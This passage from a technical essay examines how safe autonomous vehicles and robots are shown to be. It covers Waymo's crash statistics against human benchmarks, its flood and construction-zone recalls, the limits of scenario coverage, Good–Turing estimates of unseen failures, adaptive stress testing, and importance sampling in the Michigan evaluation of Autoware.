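Teoh and colleagues provide a better comparison than the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which includes freeways and counts people killed instead of vehicles involved. In the areas they studied, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles off the freeways, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. Waymo's observed rate is a third of this, but the upper bound on its rate is slightly above the human rate. At the human rate, Waymo would be expected to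 have about six fatal crashes, with about a 6% chance of two or fewer. If a third crash was fatal, the chance of three or fewer is 15%. The record suggests that Waymo is involved in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers, but it narrowly fails to show this with 95% confidence.

Both crashes should count, even though someone else may have caused them, because the human figure also includes crashes in which the driver did nothing wrong. The benchmark is only a rough match because it leaves out Atlanta, ends in 2024, and gives no extra weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Location could matter a good deal, since Waymo's own benchmark for serious crashes is about four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. If the properly weighted human rate were 3 per 100 million miles, two fatal crashes would already be few enough.

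With no further deaths, the bound would fall below 2.2 at about 286 million miles, which Waymo probably reached within about a month. One more fatal crash would raise the required distance to about 350 million miles. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane. That crash happened outside the five areas and after the June cut-off. Anyone who repeats the calculation at every release and stops at the first favourable result will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

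### Changing software, chosen benchmarks and other companies

Waymo's software changed over the course of the 271.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* treats each software release as an abrupt change in the risk, so that Waymo's system of mid-2023 is a different risk from that of mid-2024. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total and that dividing the miles by release would leave too few crashes to compare. The reduction in injury crashes has also been stable, at 80% after 7.1 million miles, 82% at the end of 2025 and 82% six months later, even though about a third of all the miles were driven in those six months. This makes a hidden decline in safety less likely, but the next release could still be worse.

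A similar problem arises in new cities, where evidence about common outcomes builds up faster than evidence about rare ones. In Atlanta, Waymo had about seven injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, where human drivers would have had 56. That is already strong evidence that it has fewer injury crashes than they do. Waymo also reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes there, meaning it had none. But human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and a driver with the same crash rate as humans would have a 15% chance of having none. None of the five areas has much snow, so the record provides no evidence about driving in snow.

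Waymo also chooses which comparisons to display. In 2025 it removed police-reported crashes of all severities from its page, and wrote in its release notes that California's figures are difficult to compare with those of other places (Waymo, 2025). In the study of the first 7.1 million miles, the reduction was 55% for these crashes and 80% for injuries, so Waymo removed one of its less flattering results. It still offers the figures for download, along with the data needed to repeat its calculations. Teoh and colleagues' 68% is an independent estimate for roughly the same kind of crash.

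Another objection is that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Comparing Waymos with this average is useful for showing what happens when they replace ordinary traffic, but it does not show that they drive as well as a sober, attentive person. That comparison is hard to make because nobody has good data on how many miles such people drive. Teoh and colleagues also caution that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a deployment "safe".

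Waymos also often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Hubbard (2026) reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of the company's miles in California are driven without a passenger. In Jang's data, 28% of driverless crashes caused an injury, against 66% of human ones, and empty cars account for about 42% of that gap. Empty cars cannot explain all of Waymo's advantage, because its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82%.

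These findings cannot be extended to other companies' fleets, for which there is no comparable evidence that they are safer or less safe than human drivers. Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers*, was sceptical of enthusiasts who expect Waymo, Tesla and Zoox alike to transform road safety. Only Waymo publishes the driverless mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Understanding AI found that Tesla redacts the narratives from its federal reports. The Chinese operator Apollo Go announced more than 118 million driverless miles by February 2026, but China releases no public crash data.

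### A low average and one dangerous behaviour

In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software might let them "slow and then drive into standing water" on faster roads, according to NHTSA (2026). The average crash rate would be a poor way to detect such a fault. Suppose a Waymo came to a flooded road once in a million miles, drove into it every time, and injured someone one time in ten. Over 271 million miles, this would add about 27 injury crashes to the existing 183, and Waymo could still report 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

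An average over many people can likewise hide a danger to a few of them. Waymo's cars injured pedestrians in seven crashes, where human drivers would have done so in 93. If one in a hundred of the human drivers' crashes involved a wheelchair user, they would have had about one such crash. Even if Waymo has had none, its underlying rate for wheelchair users could be three times the human rate.

A behaviour that reduces injuries on average may still be wrong in a particular case. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale got out of a Waymo while it was moving. The car braked hard, ran over his foot at four miles per hour, and stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency workers lifted the car off. Understanding AI points out that staying still after a collision is usually right, because moving can drag someone who is underneath. More miles of driving would improve the estimate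 of how often Waymos injure people, but testers have to stage a situation with a foot under the wheel to find out what the car does in it.

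## Test scenarios, coverage and the contingencies nobody listed

Before testers can stage an event such as the one in Scottsdale, they have to describe it in enough detail to run. If the description is "a passenger gets out while the car is moving and falls beside it", they still have to choose the car's speed, which door the passenger uses, the slope of the road and the position of the passenger's foot.

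*ROBOVAST* (Pasch, Wiest and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios at three levels that are common in testing. An abstract scenario names what can vary and how the parts relate. A logical scenario adds a range for each parameter, such as a speed between 1 and 10 miles per hour and a slope of up to 10%. A concrete scenario fixes every value, such as a speed of 4 miles per hour and a slope of 2%, and is the only kind that testers can run. Testers also need constraints that rule out impossible combinations. In *ROBOVAST*'s tests of indoor robots, for example, the goal has to be reachable once the obstacles are in place. These tests vary the robot as well as its surroundings and task, because a different sensor or software setting can change the result in the same corridor.

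### What coverage counts

How much a set of tests has covered depends on what the team counts. Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have executed. It helps testers find code that no test has run, but not code that is missing. They could execute every line of a delivery robot's crossing software without noticing that no line deals with where to wait. Code coverage is even less informative for a neural network, because a single picture may run nearly all of the code, while the behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers.

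Requirements coverage is the share of written requirements that have at least one test. One run at one speed may be enough to count "the robot shall not crash into people" as covered. Learned components don't have a proper list of requirements. Koopman and Wagner (2016) observe in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* that the training data become the requirements in practice, and that nobody knows whether those data are complete.

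A team can also measure coverage by counting the situations it has tested, such as night, rain, or a child near the kerb. This measure is closer to what the public cares about, but the result depends on who wrote the list of situations. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software made no allowance for people crossing away from a marked crossing. A list based on the same assumption could have shown full coverage without including that case.

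Pasch and colleagues define coverage as the number of concrete scenarios run divided by the number of valid ones. Speeds and distances vary continuously, so testers have to choose a finite set of values for each before they can calculate coverage. If four parameters have five values each, there are 625 combinations, and 100 different tests cover 16% of them. With ten values each, the same 100 tests cover 1% of 10,000 combinations. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the team also publishes the values it chose for each parameter.

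### Twenty parameters with five values each

Even a coarse grid of parameter values soon produces too many scenarios to simulate. Twenty parameters with five values each give 5^20, or about 9.5 × 10^13, concrete scenarios. Pasch and colleagues ran roughly 110,000 short simulations in about seven hours on a cluster with up to 1,920 processors. At that rate, running every scenario once would take about 700,000 years.

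Testers often cover every pair of values instead of every full combination, because many failures need only one or two particular conditions, such as a wet floor and a heavy load. Twenty parameters with five values each form 190 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 4,750 combinations to cover. A single test covers 190 of them.

Covering every pair of values among 20 parameters with five values each takes at least 25 tests, because any two parameters have 25 combinations of values and each test contains only one of them. Fifty tests are enough. A known table of 25 tests covers all pairs of values for six such parameters. A tester can extend it to 20 by arranging the parameters in a grid of four rows and five columns and numbering each parameter's values from 1 to 5. In the first 25 tests, each row acts as a single parameter, so all the parameters in it take the same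 number. In the next 25, each column acts as a single parameter instead. Any two parameters are in different rows or different columns, so at least one of the two sets includes all 25 combinations of their values.

These 50 tests miss most combinations of three values. There are 142,500 such combinations and each test covers 1,140, so 50 tests cover at most 40%. If a robot fails only when the floor is wet, the load is heavy and the laser scanner is dirty, the tests may never include all three conditions at once. For combinations of four values, 50 tests cover at most 8%.

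In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) found that combinations of relatively few conditions caused the failures in several kinds of software. This gives some support to testing combinations of parameter values. If no failure needs more than n conditions, testing all combinations of n values is as good as testing everything. They add that this holds only if the variables take a few discrete values and the behaviour does not depend on complicated sequences of events. Neither is true of a robot in a street. It may fail at a distance of 1.3 metres when the test grid contains only 1 and 2, or only if a cyclist passes just before a pedestrian steps out. Testers can reduce the gaps between values by using software to search for failures instead of working through a fixed grid, but they still have to decide which parameters to include.

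### Ten months with a disinfection robot

In practice, teams test far fewer cases than a full grid contains, and they choose them largely by experience. In *Testing Service Robots in the Field*, Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger studied how the start-up Kelo tested a mobile robot that disinfects rooms with ultraviolet lamps. The light is dangerous to people, so the robot has cameras on all sides and switches off the lamps when it detects someone nearby.

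To choose test distances, the engineers drew a table with sensor arrangements in the rows and distances of up to ten metres in the columns. They sorted the cells into three groups: those where they were confident that the robot would detect a person or that the light would do no harm, those where they were confident that the robot would miss the person, and those where they were unsure. They ran most tests in the uncertain cells and at their borders. This method, called equivalence partitioning, saves effort by assuming that the robot behaves the same way in all cases within a group.

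The assumption is doubtful for learned perception. Koopman and Wagner warn that people's sense of what is "almost the same" does not predict how such software will respond. They show pictures of a car and a bus that neural networks no longer recognised after changes too slight to see without magnification. A cell that Kelo's engineers marked as safe could contain such failures. The person-detection tests in the written procedures also all took place in the same room, in natural light, with one person, and nobody had listed these conditions as parameters. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how well the robot detects people in a dark corridor or when one person hides another.

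The engineers partly made up for this with exploratory tests. Two or three times a week, they took the robot into real rooms without a formal plan, and one developer looked for ways to break it. Ortega and colleagues found that these sessions helped expose unusual cases that the risk assessment could have missed. When something unexpected happened, the engineers could devise a new test on the spot, and over the ten months they ran more variations than the procedures specified.

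But the records had to be matched by hand, and Ortega and colleagues could not connect 238 of the log files to any test. An outsider therefore cannot work out how much the campaign covered. The study leaves open how much testing is enough. It also notes that even with unlimited money, engineers could not produce every unusual real-world situation on demand.

### A hundred thousand simulated runs

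Simulation lets testers run far more variations and record each one. Pasch and colleagues tested a simulated TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with widely used open-source navigation software, in 5,480 concrete scenarios on five indoor maps. They planned 20 runs of each scenario to separate failures that happen every time from those that happen by chance.

| What the tests varied | Runs passed | Pass rate | Share of failures from scenarios that failed every time |
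|---|---|---|---|
| Routes, to see how closely the robot keeps to the best path | 31,714 of 32,323 | 98% | 35% |
| Sensor noise and lost messages | 26,041 of 31,450 | 83% | 33% |
| Obstacles on or near the path | 15,901 of 25,966 | 61% | 94% |

The last column can help testers decide whether to add scenarios or repeat old ones. In the obstacle tests, nearly all failures came from scenarios that the robot never passed, so testers would learn more from new scenarios. With degraded sensors, two-thirds of the failures came from scenarios that the robot sometimes passed, and a single run of each would have missed many of them. Even if the robot passes a scenario 20 times out of 20, its failure rate there may be up to 14%, at 95% confidence, by the formula for failure-free operation.

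The pass rates do not predict how often the robot would fail in a real building, because the testers chose scenarios to cause trouble, such as a box appearing one or two metres ahead of the robot, and did not try to match how often such things happen. The rates also depend heavily on the oracle, the rule that decides whether a run passes. In the obstacle tests, the oracle treats each box as a circle reaching to its corners and fails a run if the robot comes closer than a minimum distance. A robot could therefore clear the flat side of the larger boxes by nearly 20 centimetres and still fail.

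Pasch and colleagues also exclude runs in which the robot failed at start-up, because these do not concern the navigation software. The table covers 89,739 runs, which is 19,861 fewer than the 109,600 expected from 5,480 scenarios with 20 runs each. If start-up failures explain the whole difference, they outnumber all the failures in the table. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of navigation, but a hospital waiting for a delivery would count these failures.

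The navigation software's own system tests use a single map. On the campaign's five maps, failures clustered at corners, in doorways and near walls, and were rare in open areas and straight corridors, so a test on one convenient map could easily miss them. But the campaign was run entirely in simulation, with one type of robot in nearly static surroundings, and its thousands of scenarios varied only the factors the testers had thought of.

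### Known and unknown dangers

ISO 21448 (2022), the road-vehicle standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", addresses situations that developers have not thought of. It concerns harm that occurs although nothing has broken, for example because a camera cannot cope with low sun or because the specification omits a case. The standard divides situations according to whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle's behaviour in them is hazardous:

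| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Tests can confirm that the behaviour is acceptable | Developers can redesign the system or restrict where it operates |
| Unknown | Harmless, but nobody has checked | Nobody has yet found the danger |

Developers try to shrink both hazardous areas. They can work through the known dangers one by one, but they have to search for the unknown ones, for example with long drives in varied places or with randomly generated tests. Under the standard, developers must argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but they need not find every danger.

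"Unknown" here means unknown to the developers. Starship did not know that the robot waiting on the ramp in Pittsburgh was a danger, but the wheelchair users who met it did. Asking more people is therefore one way to reduce the unknown area, but only if someone asks the right question.

No amount of asking would make the list of contingencies complete. The computer scientist John McCarthy called this the qualification problem in *Circumscription* (1980). Crossing a river in a rowing boat requires unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. One can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to use, and people will still think of more. McCarthy's solution was a form of reasoning in which one assumes that nothing prevents an action unless there is some reason to think otherwise, and drops the assumption if such a reason appears.

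This is a sensible way for a robot to act but a weak basis for a test result. After a thousand trials, "the robot stops for pedestrians" means that it stops as long as every relevant condition of those trials still holds, and nobody can list all of those conditions. A physical trial at least includes real conditions that nobody listed, whereas a simulation contains only what someone has modelled. Leahy and colleagues write that modelling an unknown aspect of the environment is inherently impossible.

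### Why rare surprises can add up

Philip Koopman argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that the scenarios missing from a test list may account for most of the total risk, even if each one is extremely rare. If there are enough different kinds, a fleet will keep encountering them, and fixing one will do almost nothing to prevent the next.

Suppose two fleets each meet a dangerous surprise once in 1,000 hours on average. Fleet A has ten kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once in 10,000 hours. Fleet B has 10,000 kinds, each of which occurs once in 10 million hours. Each fleet runs for 100,000 hours and meets about 100 surprises, and its developers then perfectly fix every kind they have seen. Fleet A has almost certainly met all ten kinds, so its surprises stop. Fleet B has met about 100 of its 10,000 kinds, so its risk falls by about 1%.

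Koopman's argument is about how risk is distributed and does not show that the risk is high. Most people would accept Fleet B if it met a dangerous surprise only once in a billion hours, however many kinds of surprise there were. Nobody can tell by reasoning alone whether a particular robot is more like Fleet A or Fleet B. The robot's log of surprises can help, because Fleet A's log is full of repeats and Fleet B's has hardly any.

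### Estimating what is still unseen

In *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953), the statistician I. J. Good gave a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If a log contains N events, and n1 kinds appear in it exactly once, that chance is about n1/N.

To see why, suppose the events arrived in random order. The last one was new when it arrived only if its kind appears nowhere else in the log. Each of the N events is equally likely to have come last, and n1 of them are the only one of their kind, so the chance that the last event was new is n1/N. The chance that the next event will be new is nearly the same. The estimate does not require knowing how many unseen kinds there are.

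Suppose a delivery company starts with a list of test situations and logs every event that is not on it. After 50 days, it has 200 such surprises:

| Times a kind appears in the log | Kinds | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 5 | 110 |
| 3 to 9 | 9 | 36 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 56 | 200 |

The estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is 30/200, or 15%. A formula by Warren Esty (1983), which also uses the number of kinds seen twice, gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 22%. At four surprises a day, the company should expect about four new kinds a week. Perfectly fixing all 56 kinds would still leave about 15% as many surprises as before. The estimate would be close to zero for Fleet A in the earlier example and about 99% for Fleet B.

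Like the calculations from failure-free operation, the estimate assumes stable conditions and independent events. The company cannot use a log from a dry summer to predict what unexpected events the robots will meet in the first snow. It should also count a storm as one event, even if the storm affects many robots. If a storm floods one street and 40 robots get stuck there, counting each robot separately adds 40 events of a single kind to the log and lowers the estimate from 15% to about 12.5%, although the company has learned almost nothing about other kinds of unexpected events.

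The estimate also depends on which problems someone counts as the same kind. In 2026, Waymo issued recalls over flooded roads and, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), over freeway construction zones. In November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). If closed lanes and construction zones are different kinds, all four problems appear once and the estimate is 100%. If they are the same kind, the estimate is 50%. Four events are far too few for a serious estimate, but the choice of categories affects estimates from long logs in the same way.

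A useful rule is to treat events as one kind if the same fix would deal with all of them, though testers may find out only later whether it does. Waymo's remedy for the construction-zone recall included software to recognise such zones better, and the company began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. The November recall over closed lanes suggests that this remedy did not cover every form of the problem.

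The estimate's most serious limitation is that it ignores severity. A plastic bag on the pavement and a flooded underpass each count as one event. The company could restrict the log to surprises that injured someone, but it would then probably have only a handful of events, all different, and a very imprecise estimate near 100%. Good and Turing's method is best suited to showing that a search is unfinished, and a low estimate does not establish that the remaining surprises are harmless.

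### Driving into floods

Waymo's recall over flooded roads shows that a danger can go unaddressed even when the robot recognises it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that a Waymo was swept into a creek in San Antonio, apparently the same car.

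Waymo had anticipated flooding in general, since its software could detect it. Tests covering every pair of parameter values would have included deep water on a fast road, if water depth and speed limit were among the parameters. The recall report gives no cause, so outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo had tested that combination.

In the terms of ISO 21448, the danger was now known. On the day of the incident, Waymo responded with weather controls and map changes that kept its cars away from higher-speed roads when and where the risk of flooding was elevated. This interim measure relied on predicting where water would be rather than improving the cars' ability to judge it, and a month later it failed in Atlanta. Waymo said that the flooding there came before the official flash-flood advisory and that such alerts were only one of the signals it used, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations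 paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026).

An AJC videographer in Atlanta got stuck three times on one Waymo journey. By her account, the car drove into one flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it took the lane with deeper water while other cars got through more easily in the next lane. Waymo did not answer AJC's question about what a car would do if a burst water main flooded the road, which no weather forecast would predict. By 21 May, Waymo had paused service in five cities.

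In San Francisco that November, a Waymo made the opposite mistake. Two lanes of Oak Street had flooded, with water spouting from manholes, and the car stopped in front of the water in one of the few lanes still passable (Barmann, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, 2026). A passenger elsewhere in the city said his car had pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half. Waymo suspended service for the rest of the day. The following week, it paused service across the Bay Area before a forecast storm (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026).

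Adding "flood" to a list of scenarios is easy compared with deciding what the robot should do in each one. Under the pass criterion "stops at floodwater", the behaviour in San Antonio would have failed, but the behaviour on Oak Street would have passed. A better criterion would have to take into account how deep the water is, whether it is moving, whether another lane is open and what is coming up behind.

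### Does a competent robot need a list?

One reply is that robots need general competence instead of a complete list of contingencies. Nobody gives human drivers a list of everything that might happen. Someone who has never seen a burst water main can still recognise deep water, watch whether other cars get through, and turn round if they don't. This is persuasive as advice about design. Leahy and colleagues explain that autonomous systems are needed where there are too many variations to program a response to each one. A robot that understood water would not need separate rules for flooding from storms, burst mains and high tides.

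Human drivers are not a perfect model. Barmann reports that on the morning the Waymo blocked Oak Street, San Francisco firefighters also had to rescue two people stranded in their cars by floodwater. A driving test can be short because the examiner can assume that the candidate has spent years among people, roads and puddles. Testers cannot assume this about a robot, so they must also establish its general competence, which they can only do by observing it in particular situations.

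Testers can make test scenarios informative by keeping them secret from the developers or by having outsiders invent them. They can also introduce unexpected conditions without devising a street scene. Koopman and Wagner describe tests that feed abnormal data into a vehicle's software, such as a clock that runs backwards, out-of-date readings or values that are not numbers. These tests commonly found defects that extensive field testing had missed, including basic design faults.

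Records from actual use can also roughly measure competence. Suppose the delivery company checks how its robots handled each of the 56 kinds of surprise the first time they met it, and finds that they did something dangerous in six cases, or 11%. The company expects 0.6 new kinds a day, so if the robots do equally well on those, a new kind of surprise will lead to dangerous behaviour about once every 16 days. The company could halve that rate by halving either the number of new kinds, through better listing and testing, or the share that the robots handle dangerously, through greater competence.

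The calculation may be too optimistic, because the kinds of situation that have not yet appeared are generally rarer, and robots may handle rarer situations worse. It also requires someone to judge which behaviour is dangerous or competent in a situation nobody anticipated. Leahy and colleagues regard defining "correct" in such cases as a challenge. The two floods show why, since it was wrong to drive on in San Antonio but also wrong to stop on Oak Street.

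## Simulation and the search for rare failures

Testers can observe far more situations in a simulator than on the street, but if these occur in realistic proportions, almost all are uneventful. If the simulation is accurate, a car that crashes once in a million miles will also crash about once in a million simulated miles. Testers therefore make dangerous situations more common in simulation than they are in reality, to find failures that developers can fix or to estimate how often failures will happen in use. A search that finds a hundred collisions may be very useful to developers, but nobody can work out a crash rate from it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) adds a third aim, finding the most likely failure.

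### How a search works

A simple search runs a scenario, measures how close the robot came to a collision, changes the parameters slightly, and keeps the change if the robot comes closer on the next run. In traffic, a collision is nearly always possible because another car can swerve into the robot's lane at the last moment. A search that only minimises distance may therefore find crashes too unlikely to matter.

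Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues describe in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), looks for the most likely failure instead. Testers need a simulator, a definition of failure, and a model that gives a probability to every disturbance, such as a gust of wind or another driver's swerve. A program then learns by trial and error to cause failures:

1. The simulator starts from a fixed situation.
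2. At each time step, the program chooses a disturbance, and the simulator works out how the system under test responds.
3. The program scores the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, which is more negative the rarer the disturbance.
4. At the end of the run, it gains a fixed bonus if the system failed. Otherwise it loses points in proportion to the distance by which the system avoided failure.
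5. The program shifts its choices towards those that scored well and starts again.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the most probable sequence that ends in failure gets the best score. Suppose a robot collides with a cyclist after either one swerve with a probability of one in a million, which scores −13.8, or three ordinary events with a probability of one in 50 each, which together score −11.7. The three events score higher because together they are eight times as likely as the swerve.

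Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft for near collisions and found one in 18 of them. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond, so the instruction no longer suited their positions. Because the search was designed to find near collisions, the 18% does not estimate how often they would occur. When other researchers simulated about six million encounters without a search, a later prototype had a near collision in only 1.7 out of 10,000.

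Searches can also find failures in commercial software that random simulation misses. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested an autonomous truck's driving software by adding errors to its estimate of a nearby vehicle's position. In 2,000 runs with random errors, the truck never collided. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in about 95% of 300 further runs, but nearly all the collisions followed a similar pattern. A second method started with random errors, kept those from the 30% of runs in which the truck came closest to a collision, trained a generator to produce similar errors, and repeated the process. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but these were more varied and involved errors that were more likely to occur. In four of the nine, the truck could not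 have braked in time, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planning software.

Testers can also use a language model to turn a written description of a dangerous situation, such as a car tailgating, into a traffic scene that a simulator can run, as in *PCASim* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

### Why a failed search is weak evidence

The truck's 2,000 random runs put a 95% upper bound of about 0.15% on its collision rate, given the assumed errors. A guided search that finds no failures gives no such bound, because its runs are not a random sample of the situations the robot will meet. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the 82 encounters in which their search found no near collision were safe or the search had missed one.

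Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, show how much a search can miss. They trained three programs to steer two ships into the path of a third, which had software for avoiding collisions. From the same 100 starting situations, the programs caused collisions in 68, 58 and 54. Even the least successful program caused a collision in a situation where the other two failed. Chance in training also affected the results. Five programs trained with identical settings caused between 58 and 71 collisions.

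When Sitorus and colleagues replaced the avoidance software with a different version, their best program caused only 19 collisions. After further training against the new version, it caused 55. A tester who saw only the first result might have concluded that the new version was much safer. At least 55 of the situations could lead to a collision, and the first search had found at most 35% of them. If a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a collision is possible, a failed search with a 35% detection rate should lower that figure only to about 39%. For a new robot, nobody knows the detection rate in advance.

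### Turning staged trouble into a rate

Importance sampling lets testers make failures common and still estimate how often they happen in reality. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in actual use, and let f(x) be 1 if the robot fails in that situation and 0 if it does not. The failure probability μ is the sum of p(x)f(x) over all situations. Testers now choose a different distribution, q, in which trouble comes up more often. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

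μ = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x)

The last expression is an average over situations drawn from q, with each failure weighted by p(x)/q(x). Testers can therefore estimate it by running n situations drawn from q, adding up the weights of the failures, and dividing by n. If q makes a failure 10,000 times as common as it really is, that failure has a weight of 1/10,000.

Suppose a robot fails with probability 10⁻⁶ per run. The standard error of a count is about its square root, so an estimate with a 10% standard error needs about 100 failures, which take about 10⁸ runs to produce with ordinary sampling. If the sampling distribution q raises the probability of every failing situation by the same factor, so that failures have a total probability of 10⁻², about 10⁴ runs are enough. Each of the 100 failures then has a weight of 10⁻⁴, so the estimated failure probability is still 100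 × 10⁻⁴ / 10⁴ = 10⁻⁶. On the cluster that Pasch and colleagues used for their indoor robot, this would reduce the simulation time from about nine months to 40 minutes.

An ideal q would generate only failures, in their true proportions, and a single run would give the exact probability of failure. But testers would have to know all the failures and that probability to construct it. In practice they guess q or learn it from earlier runs, and they may leave out some failures.

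Suppose a robot can fail in two ways: cyclists cutting in cause failures with probability 0.2 × 10⁻⁶, and floodwater causes them with probability 0.8 × 10⁻⁶. The testers' sampling distribution q makes cyclists cut in often but never includes water. After 10⁴ runs, they have about 100 failures and an estimate of 0.2 × 10⁻⁶, with an apparent standard error of 10%. The true failure rate is five times as high, and more runs from the same q would reduce the standard error without correcting the estimate.

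The formula is valid only if q gives some probability to every situation in which the robot can fail, and a very small probability hardly helps. If q produces the fatal floodwater once in a million runs, a campaign of 10⁴ runs has a 1% chance of meeting it. If the floodwater comes up, that one failure has a weight of 0.8 and raises the estimate to about 80 times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average, but it will be far too low in 99 campaigns out of 100.

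This also happens with automatic methods. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example with three separate regions of failure, in which one sampler misses the third and produces a clearly biased estimate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that searches, similarly, tend to settle on a single failure. A q learned from such a search may therefore cover only that failure.

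Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, warn that standard statistical checks may not reveal the error. They propose estimating an upper bound on the failure probability, using a learned boundary drawn widely enough to enclose all the failures. Their guarantee requires that making a disturbance larger never turns a failure into a pass. This is plausible for the load on a beam but doubtful for a robot, which may stop for a large obstacle and drive into a small one.

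### The University of Michigan's test of Autoware

In October 2026, researchers at the University of Michigan published a two-part study that used both chosen scenarios and importance sampling. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, and *Part II* (2026) applies it to Autoware.Universe, an open-source program for self-driving cars. The testers did not need access to the program's internal workings, so an outside body could use the same method on a commercial car.

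The first test covers 14 driving competencies, such as responding to another car cutting in. It sorts the possible cases by how hard the tested car must brake, accelerate or swerve to avoid a collision. For a cut-in, low risk means braking at 0.27 to 1.96 metres per second squared, medium risk up to 4.41, and high risk up to 7.06, the limit on a dry road. The testers left out trivial and impossible cases and sampled high-risk cases most densely. They ran 783 cases three times each, and the car failed a competency if it collided even once.

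Autoware passed six of the 14. It coped with cut-ins, following another car, a car drifting over from the next lane, pedestrians at a crosswalk, a stopped car partly blocking the lane, and traffic lights. It failed the other eight:

| Competency failed | Cases | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming car drifting into its lane | 51 | 71% |
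| Car turning left across its path | 99 | 56% |
| Car merging into a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Making a right turn | 37 | 32% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Car turning right in front of it | 72 | 3% |
| Making a left turn across traffic | 91 | 3% |

These percentages depend on the mix of cases and are not crash rates. A pass does not necessarily mean good driving. At crosswalks, Autoware usually waited several seconds after the pedestrian had gone, but in six of 150 runs it moved off less than a second afterwards.

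Liu and colleagues aim for 95% confidence that a car that passes has the competency. They assume that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones, over a wider range for easy cases than for hard ones. In their calculation for cut-ins, they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero, so the confidence figure is only as reliable as this assumption. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) rejects the related assumption that a car that passes a critical test will pass less critical ones, and reports experiments in which eight autopilots lacked the properties needed for such reasoning.

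The second test estimates a crash rate by putting the car in simulated traffic at Mcity, the university's test site, on a route with traffic lights and roundabouts. Models based on recorded driving control the other cars, and each simulated driver occasionally overlooks a nearby vehicle. Liu and colleagues adjusted the frequency of these errors until the mix of crashes resembled that of real traffic. The simulated human drivers then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This is a useful check, but weaker than it looks, because the adjustment was meant to produce realistic crash frequencies.

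To make dangerous situations more common, the program scores every possible manoeuvre of each nearby car by multiplying the probability that a human driver would make it by the probability that it would cause a crash. It then picks the most dangerous car and makes its risky manoeuvres more frequent. To correct for this, it weights each result by the product of p/q over all time steps, where p is the probability of the car's manoeuvre in normal driving and q is its probability in the simulation. After about 3,500 laps, the estimated crash rate for Autoware was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash every 330 miles, which is about 1,000 times the human rate.

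Autoware crashed so often that ordinary simulation would have produced 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. At the human crash rate, that would take 33 million miles, so importance sampling would save far more time with a safer car. But the program estimates how dangerous a manoeuvre is by using a model of human driving in place of the car under test. If the car fails in a situation that would be safe for a human driver, the program won't identify that situation as one to make more common. Most of the remaining failures of a very good car may be of this kind.

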